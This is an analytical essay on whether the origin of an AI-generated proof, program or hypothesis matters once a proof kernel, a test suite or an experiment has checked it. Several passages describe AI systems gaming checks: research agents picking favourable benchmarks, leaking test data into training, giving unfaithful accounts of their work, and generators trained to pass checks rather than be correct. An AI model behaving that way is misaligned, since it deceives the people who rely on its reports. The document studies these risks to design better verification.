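# Does it matter where an AI-generated claim came from once it has been verified?

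## Discovery, justification and what it means to verify a claim

AI systems now produce mathematical proofs, computer programs and scientific hypotheses. Before anyone relies on such a result, somebody usually checks it. A computer goes through the proof step by step, a set of tests runs against the code, or a laboratory carries out the experiment that the hypothesis calls for. Once the result has passed, an editor or an engineer must decide whether to accept it. On one view, where it came from no longer matters, because the check has settled things. On another view, its origin should still affect the decision, perhaps a little or perhaps a great deal. Philosophers of science argued over a closely related question for much of the twentieth century, mostly with human scientists in mind.

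The *generator* is the person or AI system that produced the claim, and the *checker* is the person, program or experiment that tests it. *Provenance* means who or what produced the claim, by what process, from what data and after how many attempts. *Verification* means a test of the claim that someone can run without relying on the generator's word. A model's report that it has gone over its own answer and found no mistakes is therefore not verification, though it may have some value as testimony.

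The question "Does it matter where it came from?" also combines separate questions about truth, understanding and credit. A proof can be correct even if no human can explain why it works, and a team that copied a correct proof may deserve no credit for it. Provenance clearly matters to credit, because giving credit means judging who did what. It is much less clear whether provenance matters to truth, and the decision to accept or reject a claim depends mostly on truth.

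### Reichenbach, Popper and Kekulé's dream

The standard vocabulary comes from Hans Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938). Reichenbach observed that actual thinking, even that of scientific geniuses, is vague, wanders, and skips steps that a full exposition would need. Epistemology, the theory of knowledge, therefore could not be both logically complete and faithful to psychology. He left actual thought processes to psychologists and gave philosophers a *rational reconstruction* to study, a tidied version of the reasoning with the missing steps filled in. For example, a mathematician finds a theorem in one way and presents it in print in another. Finding it belongs to the *context of discovery*, and presenting it belongs to the *context of justification*. Reichenbach held that epistemology deals only with justification.

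Karl Popper had drawn a similar but sharper line four years earlier. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, he held that the act of conceiving a theory neither calls for logical analysis nor allows it. He thought that how an idea occurs to someone, whether it is a musical theme or a scientific theory, is a matter for empirical psychology. Logical analysis begins once the idea exists, when people can ask whether it is testable and whether it contradicts other statements. Popper used the word "discovery" more narrowly than some earlier writers, which can confuse a modern reader. William Whewell, writing in 1840, also thought that nobody could trace the origin of a "happy thought", but he counted testing it as part of the discovery.

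Twentieth-century philosophers often read Bacon, Newton and their successors as holding nearly the opposite view, that knowledge is secure because somebody obtained it in the right way, so a good origin counts as evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, more recent historical work has found that the contrast was never so sharp. People still rely on the older idea whenever they argue that a result deserves trust because a careful process produced it.

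The stock example on the other side is August Kekulé and the structure of benzene. At a celebration in Berlin in 1890, Kekulé said he had dozed by the fire in Ghent and watched chains of atoms twist like snakes, until one seized its own tail. The historian of chemistry Rocke, in *It Began with a Daydream*, dates the episode to early 1862, if it happened as Kekulé described. When Kekulé proposed the ring in a short paper in January 1865, he left out the dream and argued from chemical evidence.

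Kekulé's benzene ring is a better example than the usual telling suggests, because the same idea, with the same origin, was indefensible in 1862 and respectable in 1865, and only its justification had changed. Proposing a structure was easy, since one can draw more than 200 arrangements of six carbon and six hydrogen atoms. In 1861 and 1862 chemists also wrongly believed that benzene came in two forms, and as Rocke points out, Kekulé's hypothesis could not have survived that and similar "facts". Research in 1863 and 1864 removed the errors and began to show that replacing one of benzene's hydrogen atoms gives a single compound, while replacing two gives three different ones, as a chemist would expect from a ring.

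Scholars still dispute whether Kekulé had the dream. Rocke is inclined to believe him, but others think he made it up, and one scholar has called him a fraud who wanted to claim priority over rivals. The dispute is about credit, and chemists don't need to resolve it to know the shape of benzene. Kekulé himself seems to have seen the matter this way. *August Kekulé* (Hafner, 1979) quotes a passage in which he urged his colleagues to learn to dream, but warned them not to publish their dreams before the waking mind had examined them.

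### When an origin is evidence

Philosophers have traditionally said that anyone who conflates the two contexts commits a *genetic fallacy* (Ward, 2010, *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*). In its simplest form, the fallacy is to reject a claim because of where it came from, such as denying that benzene is a ring because Kekulé dreamt it. Textbooks disagree about whether accepting a claim because of its origin is the same mistake.

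Nobody could avoid this kind of reasoning entirely, though. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who cannot evaluate the tree of possible chess games but trusts a move recommended by Deep Blue because of what they know about the program. The move's origin is their only evidence, and it is good evidence. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, states the general argument: a certain process produced this belief; the process yields true beliefs much more often than false ones; therefore the belief is true. This reasoning is not fallacious, because the premises make the conclusion probable, though they do not guarantee it.

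The reverse argument is harder to make, according to Klement, because learning that a belief came from an unreliable process does not show that it is false. Even a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right half the time. To infer that a belief is false, we would need to know that it came from an *anti-reliable* process, which yields false beliefs much more often than true ones. Klement thinks such processes are rare.

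That seems right for yes-or-no questions and too generous elsewhere. A random guess at a six-digit number is almost always wrong. Klement allows for something like this in a brief exception, the astrologer who makes a very detailed prediction about someone's life. A long proof of a hard theorem resembles the astrologer's prediction more than it resembles the eight-ball's "yes", because it has so many places to go wrong. If a source has a poor record with long proofs and nobody has checked the latest one, its origin is a perfectly good reason to expect an error in it. (An error in the proof would not make the theorem false, of course.)

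*Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, states that from a strictly logical point of view, the origin of a belief is irrelevant to its truth value if the believer has an independent justification for it. Yudkowsky similarly says that evidence can become so clear-cut that the source stops mattering. The ring structure of benzene would be just as well established if chemists had got the idea from random computer images or a fraudulent spiritualist. Without such evidence, he thinks people should consider the source, and he uses Hal Finney's term for doing this properly, "the genetic heuristic".

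Both formulations depend on the qualifiers "independent" and "clear-cut", but neither qualifier comes with a measure. How strong a check must be before a claim's origin stops mattering has to be answered in terms of probabilities.

### Hanson, Kuhn and the minimal distinction

Norwood Hanson objected to Popper's view of discovery as a hunch that nobody can analyse. Following the American philosopher Charles Peirce, he argued that new hypotheses come from a kind of inference called *abduction*. If a hypothesis of a certain type would explain some surprising phenomena as a matter of course, there is good reason to work out a hypothesis of that type. Hanson thought Kepler had reasoned this way in discovering that Mars has an elliptical orbit.

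The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects the replies, which are fairly damaging. Hanson's account of Kepler does not fit the historical record. Too many hypotheses can explain any given set of surprises, so the pattern does not narrow them down enough. It also leaves unexplained how someone conceives a hypothesis, since it describes only how they judge whether an idea they already have is promising. Herbert Simon and his colleagues made a more concrete case for rational discovery by writing programs that used rules of thumb to search through possibilities. Their program BACON recovered Kepler's third law from data, and the later KEKADA simulated the discovery of the Krebs cycle in biochemistry. Critics replied that such a program could not work out for itself which data were relevant or what form of law to look for.

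Even if Hanson was right, his conclusion matters little to someone who receives a claim that has already passed a check. He concluded that a hypothesis deserves further work, and somebody has already done at least some of that work. A sensible route to an idea is a reason to test it, but it doesn't show how the test came out.

Thomas Kuhn's objection is more fundamental and harder to state precisely. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he wrote that he had grown up with distinctions of this kind but found them "extraordinarily problematic" when he tried to apply them to real cases of scientists gaining and accepting knowledge (quoted in García and Ilcic, *The good old discovery-justification distinction*, 2025). He came to think that they belonged to a theory of knowledge, which has to be tested against historical evidence like any other theory. Their defenders had treated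 them as neutral starting points.

Paul Hoyningen-Huene, a philosopher who had worked with Kuhn, calls Kuhn's early criticism "absolutely enigmatic" in *Pablo Melogno and Thomas Kuhn* (2025). He admits that he left its most puzzling passage out of his first paper on the subject because he did not understand it. When he returned to the passage in 2006, he found that Kuhn was rejecting a set of three linked claims: that innovation divides into a phase of discovery and a phase of justification, that discovery has no structure for logic to examine, and that logic is enough to account for justification.

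The attack on logic as the whole of justification is clearest in Kuhn's later essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, which lists five marks of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Scientists share these criteria, but the criteria are imprecise and conflict with one another. Copernicus's astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died, and Ptolemy's was more consistent with the physics of the day. Copernicus's system was simpler for describing the rough outline of the planets' motions, because it needed one circle per planet where Ptolemy's needed two, but computing a planet's position on a given night was about equally laborious in both. Competent people could therefore apply the same criteria and disagree. Many philosophers took this as a claim that science is irrational,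 a reading Kuhn called a total misunderstanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* describes their reception of his ideas as hostile.

How much of this applies to a checked AI result depends on the check. Kuhn was writing about choices between whole theories, where no procedure returns a yes or a no. A computer that checks a formal proof does follow such a procedure, and its result doesn't depend on anyone's preference for simplicity. An experiment is closer to Kuhn's cases, because someone has to judge how much a favourable result supports the hypothesis. But even when that judgment involves values, this does not by itself make the hypothesis's origin relevant, because two scientists can weigh simplicity against scope differently without either of them caring who proposed the theory.

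In *Context of discovery versus context of justification and Thomas Kuhn*, Hoyningen-Huene responded to the dispute by asking what people had been disagreeing about, and found that they had used one label for several distinctions. Some philosophers meant a sequence in time, first the idea and then the test. Others were contrasting what can be studied empirically with what can be assessed by logic, or separating the philosopher's job from the historian's and the psychologist's. He also identified a minimal version that, as far as he knew, nobody had attacked. It separates describing what happened from evaluating a claim by epistemic standards. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, quotes a formulation by Sturm and Gigerenzer that reduces this distinction to two questions about any claim *p*: "How did someone come to accept that *p*?" and "Is *p* justified?"

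This moves the boundary between discovery and justification. As Leplin noted in an earlier discussion, descriptions of how people evaluated an idea belong to discovery, as do descriptions of how they thought of it. Justification concerns whether a referee, human or machine, was entitled to approve a proof, not the historical fact that the referee approved it.

Aufrecht doubts that the minimal version is a core that everyone shares, and offers Reichenbach as a counterexample. His context of justification was partly descriptive, because the rational reconstruction had to preserve any logical errors in the scientist's reasoning. Judging those errors was a separate, "critical" task. She seems to be right about Reichenbach, but she also grants that the minimal version can be useful, and it only needs to be useful here.

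From here on, this report uses "discovery" and "justification" in this minimal sense because it leaves open whether a claim's origin matters once the claim has been verified. Two questions can be different even if the answer to one is evidence for the other. As Hoyningen-Huene says, people who agree to separate description from evaluation can still argue about whether evaluating a discovery requires knowing its history. Philosophers who write about AI now argue about this question.

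### Three kinds of check

The strictest check in mathematics is a *proof assistant*, a program in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language that a computer can process. *Lean* is a widely used one. Much of Lean helps users find proofs, for instance by filling in routine steps. Users don't have to trust those parts, because every finished proof goes to the *kernel*, a small component that accepts a proof only if each step follows fixed logical rules. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof. Users need the kernel to be *sound*, meaning that it never accepts a false statement. Most Lean proofs draw on *Mathlib*, the main community library of mathematics in Lean, whose definitions human experts have reviewed.

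Programmers usually check a program with a *test suite*, a collection of inputs paired with the results the program should give. Suppose a function should report whether a given year is a leap year, and its tests cover 2022 to 2025. A function that checks only whether the year is divisible by four will pass them all but get 2100 wrong, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The tests show how the program behaves on the tested inputs, and any conclusion about other inputs is extrapolation. The full standard is the *specification*, the written statement of what the program must do, which here is the calendar rule. Programmers can sometimes prove that code meets its specification for every input, but most code is only tested.

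An *experiment* tests a hypothesis by checking something it predicts. Carl Hempel, in *Scientific Inquiry*, gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis's search for the cause of childbed fever at the Vienna General Hospital in the 1840s. In 1844 the disease killed 260 of the 3,157 mothers in the First Maternity Division, or 8.2 per cent, against 2.3 per cent in the Second Division next door. One conjecture was that the cause was terror, because a priest on his way to the dying had to walk through the First Division's wards behind an attendant with a bell. Semmelweis persuaded the priest to come silently by another route, but the deaths did not fall. A hypothesis is false if a result it implies fails to appear, so Semmelweis dropped this one. Then a colleague died with similar symptoms after a student's scalpel punctured his finger during an autopsy. Semmelweis now suspected that doctors and students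 were carrying matter from corpses to the mothers. He ordered the students to wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and in 1848 the death rate in the First Division was 1.27 per cent.

Passing a test proves less about a hypothesis than failing one does. A hypothesis may be false even when the result it implies appears, as Semmelweis's was. He had thought that matter from corpses was essentially the only source of childbed fever. Later, he and his associates examined a woman with a festering cancer and then, after only routine washing, twelve other women, eleven of whom died. Matter from living bodies could also cause the fever, so his false hypothesis had passed a sensible test with dramatic results. Hempel concludes that favourable tests give a hypothesis some support, but that no number of them proves it.

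With any of these checks, it helps to distinguish three things. The *claim* is what someone asserts in words, the *artefact* is the formal statement, script or program that the checker tests, and the *verdict* is what the checker reports. Suppose an AI system announces a proof of the claim that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Lean cannot check an English sentence, so someone writes an artefact containing a formal statement, that for every whole number *n* there is a prime at least as large as *n*, and a formal proof of it. The kernel accepts the proof, and that acceptance is the verdict. The formal statement doesn't use the word "infinitely", so a human reader has to confirm that it means the same as the claim. Here it does, because if there are primes beyond every number, they never run out.

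If the writer mistakenly puts "for some *n*" in place of "for every *n*", the new statement is still true, because 2 is a prime at least as large as 1. The kernel will accept a proof of it as before, although the statement no longer implies that there are infinitely many primes. The kernel does not test for *fidelity*, which is the match between the claim as people understand it and the artefact that the checker tested.

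## Is the AI's output only a proposal, or part of the evidence?

When a proof assistant's kernel accepts a proof, or deaths on a ward fall after doctors begin to wash their hands, the evidence for the claim comes from something other than its source. Much AI-assisted science has no such separate evidence. For example, a chemist looking for a drug may use a neural network's prediction of a protein's shape in the next calculation as though a laboratory had measured it. Anyone deciding whether to accept a claim therefore first needs to know whether the AI only proposed it or whether the AI's output is the evidence for it. A strong enough check may make the origin of a proposed claim irrelevant, but when the output is the evidence, whether to accept the claim depends on how reliable that output is.

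### Duede's argument and Mizrahi's rule

Philosophers have discussed this mainly for *deep neural networks*, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal weights. Anyone with access can read the weights, but in general nobody can say what rules they amount to. Such a system is *opaque*, or a "black box". Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that opacity often does no harm to the resulting science. In steps, the argument runs:

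1. Nobody can follow how a deep neural network gets from its input to its output.
2. To justify a finding, scientists must be able to evaluate the reasons for it. They cannot do this if the only reasons are the internal workings of a network.
3. An output can also serve as a hint about where to look. A hint needs only a decent record of success, because nobody is offering it as a finding.
4. Scientists can justify the finding they eventually reach by means distinct from those that produced it.
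5. Where they do so, the network's opacity makes no difference to whether the finding is justified.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which is true in some cases and false in others. Duede does not claim it always holds, and gives protein folding as an example of a network's output that scientists treat as a finding in its own right. The second premise is more open to dispute than it looks, because a network can have a measured success rate even if nobody understands it. Duede answers that success on test data gives some support, but usually less than a scientific discipline demands.

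In *AI4Science and the Context Distinction* (2025), Mizrahi similarly proposes that scientists should use black-box AI in the context of discovery but not in the context of justification. Mizrahi gives two reasons. First, scientific methods should be open to scrutiny, and nobody can scrutinise what happens inside a black box. Second, an idea's origin rarely guarantees its truth, so "the computer said so" should carry no more weight than Kekulé's dream. The guideline also means that nobody should dismiss an idea because a black box produced it. Mizrahi would relax the rule for explainable AI, whose workings scientists could examine along with the rest of the justification.

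The second reason is weaker than it looks, because an origin can be good evidence without being a guarantee, as with Deep Blue's chess moves. Mizrahi also grants that if an origin bears on an idea's truth, people should assess it as part of the justification. Mizrahi then rejects dreams because they are neither reliable nor an established scientific method. A network with a long record of correct predictions might pass that test even if nobody understands how it works. The case against black boxes therefore has to rest on the first reason, that a method nobody can follow cannot support a claim even if it is usually right.

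### A conjecture about knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop. Mathematicians tell knots apart by *invariants*, quantities that stay the same however the loop is pulled. Some invariants are geometric and others are algebraic. In work published in 2021, mathematicians collaborating with the AI company DeepMind suspected a link between the two kinds, but the idea was too vague to prove. As Duede recounts, they trained a network to predict an algebraic invariant called the signature from a knot's geometric invariants. The network was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They then measured how strongly each input affected the network's performance and found that three mattered most. They used these three to define a new quantity, the *natural slope*, and conjectured how it was related to the signature.

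The first conjecture was false. The mathematicians constructed awkward cases that violated it, revised it, and proved the revised version. It states that there is a constant *c* such that, for every knot *K* in a large class called hyperbolic knots,

|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* · vol(*K*) · inj(*K*)⁻³

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj measures how narrow that space gets. Twice the signature therefore stays near the slope, though the difference can be larger when the space is large or has a narrow part.

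A score of 78 per cent would be hard to explain if the two kinds of invariant were unrelated, so the network supplied evidence that some relation existed. But the same score supported both the false conjecture and the true one. Only the proof distinguished them, and it does not depend on the network. Duede's fourth premise holds here, and the work complies with Mizrahi's guideline. One could object that measuring the influence of each input opened the black box a little. Duede replies that the mathematicians could have found the same three numbers by trying combinations of inputs. Duede also replies that the proof does not use the measurement, and this alone answers the objection.

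Suppose an AI system had written the proof as well. A proof is a clear case of justification, so someone who read Mizrahi's guideline literally might reject it. But mathematicians can check the proof, by reading it or running it through a kernel, without knowing how the AI came up with it. Until someone checks it, the proof is only a proposal, like a conjecture. It is therefore better to ask what now supports a claim than at which stage of the work someone used AI.

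Duede's other example, about earthquakes, is less clear-cut. Researchers wanted to predict where aftershocks would strike. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the best existing theory scored 0.583 and a neural network scored 0.85. The researchers then searched for known physical quantities that would reproduce the network's predictions. They found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in those predictions, none of which geophysicists had thought relevant. Duede holds that the improved theory stands by itself, because it agrees with first principles and predicts aftershocks better than the old one. In that case the network was only a guide. But anyone who supports the theory by citing its match with the network's predictions is using the network as evidence. To avoid that, they need to show that the three quantities match recorded aftershocks.

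### Protein structures as data

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. It has done this for about 200 million proteins, far more than laboratories can test. According to Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, scientists mostly use these predictions as they are for further modelling, for instance in drug discovery, and experiments come much later. In this role the AI resembles a measuring instrument, but as Žliobaitė (2025) points out, it has learned from data how to arrive at the quantity being measured, whereas older instruments use fixed, physically motivated formulas.

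AlphaFold is Mizrahi's main example of a black box, so the guideline would forbid this use. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, defends the use. He starts with the worst case. AlphaFold 3's own developers warned that it may produce plausible-looking structure in regions of a protein that have none. Rathkopf argues that such errors threaten science only if they change what researchers conclude and nobody can anticipate when they will occur. He calls errors that meet both conditions *corrosive hallucinations*.

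AlphaFold's developers guard against them in two ways. During training, they penalised structures that break known physics, for example by putting atoms too close together. They also had the system give each amino acid in the predicted structure a confidence score, called pLDDT. They trained part of the network to estimate how far off a prediction would be, using proteins whose structures laboratories had already determined. For a new protein, there is no measured structure to compare with, so the score comes entirely from the network.

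Relying on the score therefore means relying on the system that generated the prediction, so the score is not verification. It is more like the advice of a forecaster with a known record. Rathkopf reports that when laboratories later tested AlphaFold's predictions, high scores had corresponded to accurate structures with remarkable consistency. Those experiments give the score its value, but that value depends on provenance because the record belongs to a particular version of the system and the kinds of protein it has been tested on.

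Rathkopf concludes that Duede relies too heavily on the distinction between discovery and justification. He argues that a scientist who believes a high-confidence prediction has partial justification for it before any experiment. He makes the same point with GenCast, an AI weather model. One application uses its forecasts to help backcountry skiers decide whether to go out. Waiting to see whether the forecast was right would defeat the purpose, so the skiers need some justification in advance. Rathkopf seems right, and his argument also counts against Mizrahi's guideline, which would leave the skiers with a hypothesis about tomorrow's snow and no grounds for acting on it.

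How well a confidence score justifies a conclusion depends on the conclusion. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites studies that found errors in AlphaFold's predictions. In 2025, He and colleagues compared AlphaFold 3's predictions with experimental structures for 74 receptors, proteins through which cells respond to outside signals. The overall shapes were accurate, but the predicted positions of the small molecules that bind to the receptors varied widely and were often wrong. Terwilliger and colleagues had found in 2024 that even high-confidence predictions contain errors that the scores do not reveal. A chemist looking for a drug usually cares about exactly where a molecule binds, and AlphaFold's excellent record on overall shape does not show that it predicts this accurately.

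Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, take a position between Mizrahi's and Rathkopf's. They would admit opaque methods into the evidence in astronomy only where other methods provide independent checks, and they want researchers to try a new algorithm first in a domain already explored by other means. In cosmology, for example, researchers trained a network on simulated galaxies to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10 per cent from a single galaxy. But a network trained on one family of simulations failed on galaxies from another. No amount of further testing within the first family would have revealed this problem, and because the network was opaque, nobody could easily tell what it had learned.

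### Filling in what is missing

AI can also supply the missing parts of incomplete data, which makes it hard to say how much of the result is observation. The Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio dishes around the world, samples its targets so sparsely that many different images fit the same measurements, and an algorithm has to fill the gaps. A machine-learning method called PRIMO fills them with patterns learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes. It produced an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 about twice as sharp as the one published in 2019, from the same observations. But as Doboszewski and Elder explain, the simulations assumed a value for the black hole's mass that came partly from the 2019 analysis. The sharper image therefore adds no new support for that mass, and it would be a poor test of the physics in the simulations.

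Khosrowi and Finn (2025) raise the same issue for archaeology in *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?* The system IberianVoxel reconstructs broken Iberian pots as three-dimensional models. Khosrowi and Finn imagine a more powerful successor, AlphaPot, that accurately restores test pots whose original shape is known. Archaeologists give it a new fragment whose missing pieces would have shown where and when the pot was made, and it returns a detailed reconstruction. The question is whether that reconstruction is a hypothesis about the pot or evidence about it.

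Khosrowi and Finn argue that the reconstruction is at least *higher-order evidence*, a term they take from the philosopher Wendy Parker's work on computer simulation. It is evidence that other evidence exists, in this case that the thousands of pots in the training data contain information about the broken one. An archaeologist who cannot study all those pots, or would not know what to make of them, learns something new from the output. More tentatively, they suggest that the system may produce *synthetic evidence*, which is new even to experts who have the same data but could not have extracted the same patterns. This suggestion depends partly on the disputed view that patterns come into existence only when someone or something represents them. Khosrowi and Finn do not say how far historians should rely on such evidence, and they limit the argument to reconstructions of this kind.

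The modest claim is convincing, and the decision requires nothing more. Whether one calls the reconstruction higher-order or synthetic, it supports a conclusion about the pot only to the extent that the system's accuracy on test pots carries over to this one. If the missing pieces are gone for good, nobody can ever check that directly. The imagined system also has a better record than the real one, IberianVoxel. Archaeologists judged IberianVoxel's output to be in a correct Iberian style and rated its quality between good and very good, but a reconstruction can be in the right style and still have the wrong handle. If archaeologists cite a reconstructed pot as one more example of a regional pattern, they may also be reasoning in a circle, by counting again the pots from which the system learned the pattern.

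### Who can answer for the output?

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that scientists rely blindly on deep neural networks, even those with good records, because nobody can take full, informed responsibility for how they work. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check, and many philosophers hold that this requires trust. Trust in this sense is stronger than reliance, because a colleague can betray it and be held to account, whereas an instrument can only fail. Someone who uses an unfamiliar microscope trusts the people who built it and understand it. But even the developers of a deep neural network do not fully understand how it reaches a result, so Koskinen concludes that the chain of trust breaks at that point.

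Koskinen's worry does not count against the knot theorem, because Koskinen agrees with Duede that opacity is harmless when the AI suggests hypotheses and scientists justify them separately. The worry applies only when the AI's output is part of the justification. *Of opaque oracles*, a reply in the journal *Synthese*, offers AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample even in that case. It argues that what matters is that researchers have established the system's reliability by experiment and that the people who ran those tests deserve trust. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters 2024) adds that requiring full transparency before trusting an AI's output may be unusually demanding.

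The reply succeeds against the charge of blindness, at least for AlphaFold, because a person can vouch for a test of a system without being able to vouch for its internal workings. The reply is weaker against another of Koskinen's concerns. Research involves choices that depend on values, such as how many false alarms to tolerate in order to miss fewer real cases, and training a network may settle such a choice without anyone deciding it. Measuring the error rate on the relevant cases will at least reveal the choice.

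Mo is concerned with AI *agents*, which carry out long stretches of research with little supervision. Mo argues that we can accept a human scientist's explanations, even though people, like AI agents, cannot fully explain their own thinking, because the scientist has a reputation to lose, colleagues who can ask follow-up questions, and an employer who can impose sanctions. An AI agent has no reputation, nobody can sanction it, and its answers to questions may not reflect how it reached the result. As a substitute, Mo proposes *observable workflows*, in which software automatically records what the agent does as it works.

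A false story about how the agent found a proof does not weaken the proof. An experiment or a data analysis is different, because the account of what was done to the data is part of the argument for the conclusion. Mo cites a 2025 evaluation in which Luo and colleagues found four kinds of failure in two systems built to automate research, including picking favourable benchmarks and letting test data leak into training. A reader of the finished papers could easily have missed these failures, and the evaluators needed the logs and the code to detect them. On Mo's view, too, the AI's inner workings can stay opaque, but the path from the data to the conclusion must be visible.

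### When one system writes the hypothesis, the analysis and the paper

There is already a real example of this. Mo notes that the AI Scientist, built by the company Sakana, generated complete papers and passed peer review for a workshop at a major machine-learning conference in 2025. Most of these philosophers were writing about narrower systems, but their positions extend to it fairly easily.

None of them would object to the hypothesis. On Duede's argument, the problem starts with the analysis, because the means of producing the claim are no longer distinct from the means of justifying it. Someone could restore the distinction by repeating the analysis on the original data. Mizrahi would presumably accept a short statistical script that any reader can follow, even if a black box wrote it, but would reject an opaque model's conclusion about what the data show. Koskinen would ask who can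 answer for the analysis, and a human name on the title page would not help unless that person understood what the system had done. Mo would want the logs even if the paper looked sound, and a named human responsible for verifying each contribution.

Rathkopf would be the most willing to give the paper some credence as it stands. He leaves open whether general-purpose AI could become a reliable source of scientific knowledge, perhaps through groups of agents that criticise one another's hypotheses before humans run the experiments. By his own standard, however, someone has to be able to anticipate the AI's errors. AlphaFold's developers could calibrate its scores against a large archive of measured structures, but a paper on a new question has no such archive. Khosrowi and Finn similarly take AlphaPot's output seriously only after it has restored pots with known shapes.

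### Crossing out the AI's word

The AI's output is only a proposal if the claim is still well supported after setting aside every reason that depends on taking the AI's word for something. A formal proof that a kernel has accepted still counts, as does a calculation that someone else has repeated from the original data. A table of results supported only by the AI's report does not count, and neither do the AI's confidence scores or its assurance that it left out no unfavourable runs.

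If the remaining reasons support the claim as strongly as before, as they do for the knot theorem, the AI's output was only a proposal, and the next question is how strong the check was. A predicted protein structure that nobody has measured loses nearly all its support, so the output is the evidence. A claim can also lose only some of its support. For example, a geophysicist who had counted the new aftershock theory's match with the neural network as evidence for the theory can either accept the weaker case or investigate how reliable the network is.

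The same AI output can be a proposal for one claim and evidence for another. A biologist might use an AlphaFold prediction to decide which protein to study, then measure that protein's structure in the laboratory. The prediction is then only a proposal. If a colleague relies on the same prediction to report where a drug will bind, it is part of the evidence. The colleague should then be able to say how often binding positions based on AlphaFold predictions are right for proteins of that kind, and who measured this.

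## When a check makes the origin irrelevant

The proof of the knot theorem would be just as good if the mathematicians had got their conjecture from a random number generator. A function that has passed four leap-year tests has also been checked, but less conclusively, and someone deciding whether to use it might reasonably want to know who wrote it. We need probabilities to work out how strong the evidence from a check is and how much the origin still matters afterwards.

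A check *screens off* provenance when, given its result, learning the origin no longer changes the probability that the claim is true. In symbols, for every source,

P(true | pass, source) = P(true | pass)

where P(A | B) means the probability of A given B. "True" here refers to the statement that the checker actually tested. Whether people had that statement in mind is a separate matter.

### Two places where the origin enters

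Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. (A probability of 30 per cent means odds of 3 to 7.) With the source included, the rule is:

P(true | pass, source) / P(false | pass, source) = [P(true | source) / P(false | source)] × [P(pass | true, source) / P(pass | false, source)]

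The left-hand side is the odds that the claim is true, given that it passed the check. The right-hand side is the prior odds multiplied by a ratio. The prior odds depend on what share of the source's claims are true before anyone checks them. The ratio is the share of the source's true claims that pass divided by the share of its false claims that pass (its false-pass rate).

The origin matters mainly through the share of the source's claims that are true and its false-pass rate, the share of its false claims that pass the check. It can also affect how many true claims pass, for instance if a system writes correct proofs that the checker cannot read. That usually matters less, because halving the number of true claims that pass only halves the odds that a passing claim is true, whereas one source's false-pass rate can be thousands of times higher than another's.

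Suppose a generator produces 1,000 candidate claims, of which 300 are true. A check that passes 95 per cent of the true claims and 2 per cent of the false ones will pass 285 true claims and 14 false ones. A claim that passes is therefore true with probability 285/299, or about 95 per cent.

Suppose that developers trained another generator by rewarding it whenever its output passed this same check. This training rewards false claims that pass as much as true ones, so the generator may get better at passing without getting better at being right. If 40 per cent of its false claims pass and everything else is as before, the check passes 280 false claims along with the 285 true ones, and a claim that passes has only about a 50 per cent chance of being true. An editor who sees only the word "passed" cannot distinguish this case from the previous one, but someone who knows how the developers trained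 the generator might.

A strict enough check makes even a very unreliable source usable. Suppose only one in a thousand of a generator's claims is true, and the check passes 95 per cent of true claims but only one in a million false ones. Out of a million claims, 1,000 are true, and 950 of those pass. About one of the 999,000 false claims also passes. A claim that passes therefore has about a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, up from 0.1 per cent before the check.

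The table gives the probability that a claim is true once it has passed, for these two shares of true claims and three false-pass rates, assuming that 95 per cent of true claims pass.

| False-pass rate | Source with 30% true claims | Source with 0.1% true claims |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 95% | 4.5% |
| One in a million | 99.9998% | 99.9% |

In the middle row, both sources face the same check with the same false-pass rate, but a claim that passes is much more likely to be right if it came from one source than from the other. A check can therefore treat every source alike without making the origin irrelevant. For example, a referee who is equally likely to miss any author's errors will still approve mostly wrong papers if nearly all the submissions are wrong.

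### How strict is strict enough?

The origin drops out completely if the false-pass rate is zero for every source. To prove this, let *p* be the share of the source's claims that are true, *t* the share of its true claims that pass, and *f* its false-pass rate. The odds formula would now involve dividing by zero, so it is better to write Bayes' rule as an ordinary probability:

P(true | pass, source) = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

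If *f* is zero, the right-hand side becomes *pt*/*pt*, which is 1. The values of *p* and *t* can differ from source to source, but they cancel as long as neither is zero. (If either were zero, nothing from that source could pass.) Any claim that passes such a check is therefore true, whoever produced it.

The proof requires *f* to be zero for every source that might have produced the claim. If a checker never accepts a false claim from a human mathematician, but an AI system has found a way to get one accepted, the reader needs to know which of them produced the claim. The screening-off equation could also hold by accident, if one source's lower share of true claims exactly balanced its lower false-pass rate, but nobody should count on that.

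A sound proof-assistant kernel has a false-pass rate of zero by definition. Real kernels are programs and can have bugs, though, and most other checks don't come close to zero. In practice, then, one usually wants to know how small *f* has to be. Rearranging the formula, a pass gives a probability of at least *c* if

*f* ≤ *t* × [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *c*) / *c*]

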